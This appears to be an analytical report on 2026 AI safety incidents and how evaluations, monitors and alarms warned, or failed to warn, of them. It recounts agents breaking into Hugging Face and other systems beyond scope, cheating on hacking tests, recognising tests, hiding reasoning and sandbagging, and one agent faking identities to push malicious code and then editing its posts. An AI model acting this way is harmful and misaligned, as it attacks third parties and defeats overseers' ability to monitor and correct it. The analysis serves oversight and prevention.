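| Doubling time revised to 4.7 months | February 2026 | UK AISI; public from May |
| OpenAI treats a released model as High risk in hacking | February 2026 | Public |
| Models found cheating on hacking tests | By April 2026 | Public |
| Mythos Preview completes the 32-step attack | April 2026 | Public |
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and get online | May 2026 | OpenAI |
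| OpenAI's monitoring raises two alerts | 27 June and 5 July 2026 | OpenAI |

### A kind of harm and a particular attack

The public signs were imprecise, but they were enough to warn that a kind of harm had become possible. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but one complete attack shows that a model can carry one out. UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, which was sound advice regardless of who attacked first.

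Nobody could have learned from these results that the agents would belong to OpenAI or that they would attack Hugging Face. UK AISI had also described the danger as attackers directing a model against poorly defended systems, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, to find answers to a hacking test. To foresee this, an official would have had to combine the skill results with CAISI's finding that models look for answers online. Both were available by April. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, but making it did not require any secret information.

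OpenAI's alerts, by contrast, concerned a particular group of agents. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack. Stopping an evaluation is quick, and UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour when it had an alert on 28 July. OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and had the power and time to stop the evaluation, but they misinterpreted it.

### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how much harm they could enable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In February, OpenAI had released a model it treated as High, a lower level, for the first time.

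On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September. The August statement came 27 days before the release and 27 days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

The warning about Astra worked fairly well. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and said it would test the model with government agencies. But the warning came too late for the July attack and concerned a different model, since OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The attack helped prompt some of this caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the attack and the early evidence about Astra as separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

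The High rating in February did come early enough to serve as a warning. But much of OpenAI's response, including refusal training, filters and the detection of abusive accounts, protected against misuse by customers. The company says, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the July attack. It had turned them off for the evaluation. If that is right, OpenAI acted on the warning in its commercial products but left its own evaluation exposed.

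Governments should also be careful about assuming a model is safe because it is rated below Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face did not have that rating at the time. The Critical level describes the ability to attack many well-protected systems, and a model without that ability can still do serious damage to one company.

### Near misses

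A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they show how models behave in situations that nobody designed as tests.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, describes a model's attempt to get into the institute's own test infrastructure. Testers had accidentally set the model a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get in, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

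UK AISI's near miss closely resembles the Hugging Face attack, in which many of OpenAI's agents were also stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved and went outside the test for help. But UK AISI did not say when its near miss happened, and it published its account on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI had published an account of its own near misses, involving its long-running model, only one day earlier. Each organisation had seen part of the pattern, but outsiders could compare their accounts only after the attack.

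There is some evidence that studying near misses helps. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model's results on tests built from such failures also made the model safer in actual use. OpenAI also found that the model remembered its instructions less well during long jobs, and that training it to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. OpenAI gave no figures for either improvement.

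Minor misbehaviour is so common that an alarm triggered by any cheating would go off for practically every model. Every model UK AISI examined for cheating on its hacking tests tried it at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gave a rate of 12.6% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. If runs are independent, a model that cheats 12.6% of the time has a 93% chance of cheating at least once in 20 runs.

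The cheating rate also did not rise with the danger. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4, yet copies of Sol took part in the July attack. How a model cheats is probably a better sign of danger than how often it cheats. Attacking a computer outside the test is a reason to stop, whereas looking up a published answer mainly makes the test score unreliable.

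### False alarms

Suppose developers run 1,000 hacking evaluations a year, and the agents in ten of them will attack an outside organisation unless somebody intervenes. A monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the dangerous evaluations and 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Evaluations with an alarm | 9 | About 50 | About 59 |

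About 15% of the alarms are real, so an engineer who dismisses every one will be right about 85% of the time but will let nine attacks go ahead.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm an attack or a pause would do, as well as on how likely an attack is. If pausing an evaluation always prevents the attack, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile when an attack would do more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a pause. A break-in at another company is surely more than 6.5 times as harmful as losing an afternoon's testing. OpenAI's on-call staff might therefore have reasonably thought in June that the alert was probably harmless, and still been wrong to let the evaluation continue.

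General warnings can help people interpret particular alarms. If better hacking skills raise the number of dangerous evaluations from 10 to 50, the same monitor produces about 45 real alarms and 48 false ones, so nearly half are now real. An engineer who keeps dismissing alarms because last year's were mostly false will then be wrong much more often. UK AISI's April results gave developers good reason to take alerts about hacking agents more seriously, even though they contained nothing about OpenAI's test environment.

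A second check would also help. Suppose a different monitor with the same error rates examines the 59 flagged evaluations from the original example. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms about eight real alarms and two or three false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms are real. However, the combined check misses about two attacks instead of one. Two monitors that read the same transcripts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

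Asking the models whether they cheated is not much use as a second check. UK AISI found that they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Other times they considered whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway.

### Models that recognise a test

A test gives useful warning only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so testers have to guess how the models would behave unobserved.

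The earlier findings support him, since o3 mentioned possible tests more often as training went on and Mythos Preview could usually tell real work from imitations. In April 2026, UK AISI also reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite some countermeasures, and had reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

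Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real jobs and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. Suppose also that it recognises 78% of tests, which was Mythos Preview's success rate when asked to tell real work from imitations. Testers would then see misbehaviour in about 3% of runs (0.78 × 1% + 0.22 × 10%), less than a third of the real rate. The 10% and 1% are invented, and a model might recognise tests at a different rate when it isn't asked.

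The error can also go the other way, so testers can't correct for it by multiplying their results by three. A model that treats its surroundings as fictional may do things it would otherwise avoid. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet, it had concluded that it was in a simulation.

Reading a model's reasoning can help testers tell these cases apart, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to underperform on tests, it did so undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. As of December 2025, UK AISI had no evidence of models deliberately underperforming without being told to.

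One partial remedy is to look for warning signs in real work, where the model has no test to recognise. OpenAI comes close to this by replaying internal coding tasks. When a monitor flags a problem, its safeguards now page a person who can stop the job.

### What UK AISI found after the first breaches

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that UK AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

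Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs (3%), taking two. These rates may not hold outside this exercise, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project, a supply-chain attack that reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute could not be certain whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

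This incident suggests that better warnings may not be enough, because a government body with excellent information about a danger still did not change one of its own settings in time. By 25 July, the attack on Hugging Face was public, and UK AISI had published its own study of cheating four days earlier. The institute had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected the activity only when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

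Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and disabled filters. UK AISI said the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. Both reactions are understandable, because it was easy to predict that some agent would do something out of bounds but much harder to predict a campaign of fake identities aimed at one volunteer.

The institute then tested for this behaviour in full simulation, where an attack could not reach anyone, and published its results for Astra on 28 September. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of Astra with its hacking filters off completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

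OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

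These results can all be correct. OpenAI based its test on a known incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour but not a different kind. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. But an official who saw only OpenAI's tests would have thought Astra safer than Sol in this respect, and one who saw only UK AISI's would have thought it more dangerous. A government that relies on tests for warning needs several, written by different people, and preferably some that the developer has not seen.

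UK AISI's September result is still one of the better warnings in the record. It identifies a method of attack, the likely targets and a model already in use, so maintainers of open-source software know to be suspicious of new contributors who vouch for one another. It came too late to help anyone in July, because the institute started looking for this behaviour only after seeing it in its own systems.

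### Whether the money would do more good in recovery

Some surprises are unavoidable, so one could argue that governments should spend less on predicting incidents and more on recovering from them. OpenAI conceded in July that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", but concluded that companies should still use tests, combined with monitoring and the ability to pause.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive and going out of date faster. In July, the leading American models scored 76.2% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks. By 1 September, OpenAI had reported 100% for Astra. A harder version would need unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1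 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20% of the annual budget that the Associated Press reported for the American testing centre. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks.

Recovery doesn't depend on a correct forecast. Hugging Face contained the intrusion into its systems and cancelled stolen credentials before it knew who the attacker was. In UK AISI's incident, an alert volunteer and ordinary caution prevented the worst outcomes. The argument for preparing to recover is persuasive for a hospital or a small software company, which has no influence over how OpenAI runs its tests. Backups, logs and a practised response will help it whatever the next model does.

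The argument is weaker as advice to governments and developers. A victim can't start recovering until somebody notices the attack, and neither Services Australia nor the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed theirs. Some harm also can't be undone, since nobody can recall copied data, stolen weights or a released pathogen. Even in its own incident, UK AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

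The two kinds of spending also overlap, because patching and logging help both to prevent attacks and to recover from them. Organisations can also use results like UK AISI's to choose which attacks to practise for. Trying to predict which company's agents will attack which victim, and when, would probably be a poor use of public money. Responding to the alerts that developers already receive is much cheaper.

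One way to act on a warning before an incident is to agree in advance that certain signs stop a job automatically, and that only somebody outside the test team can restart it. The list of signs would have to be short, because a rule that covered every kind of cheating would stop nearly every job. The list could include an agent getting online without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its agents in late May, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.
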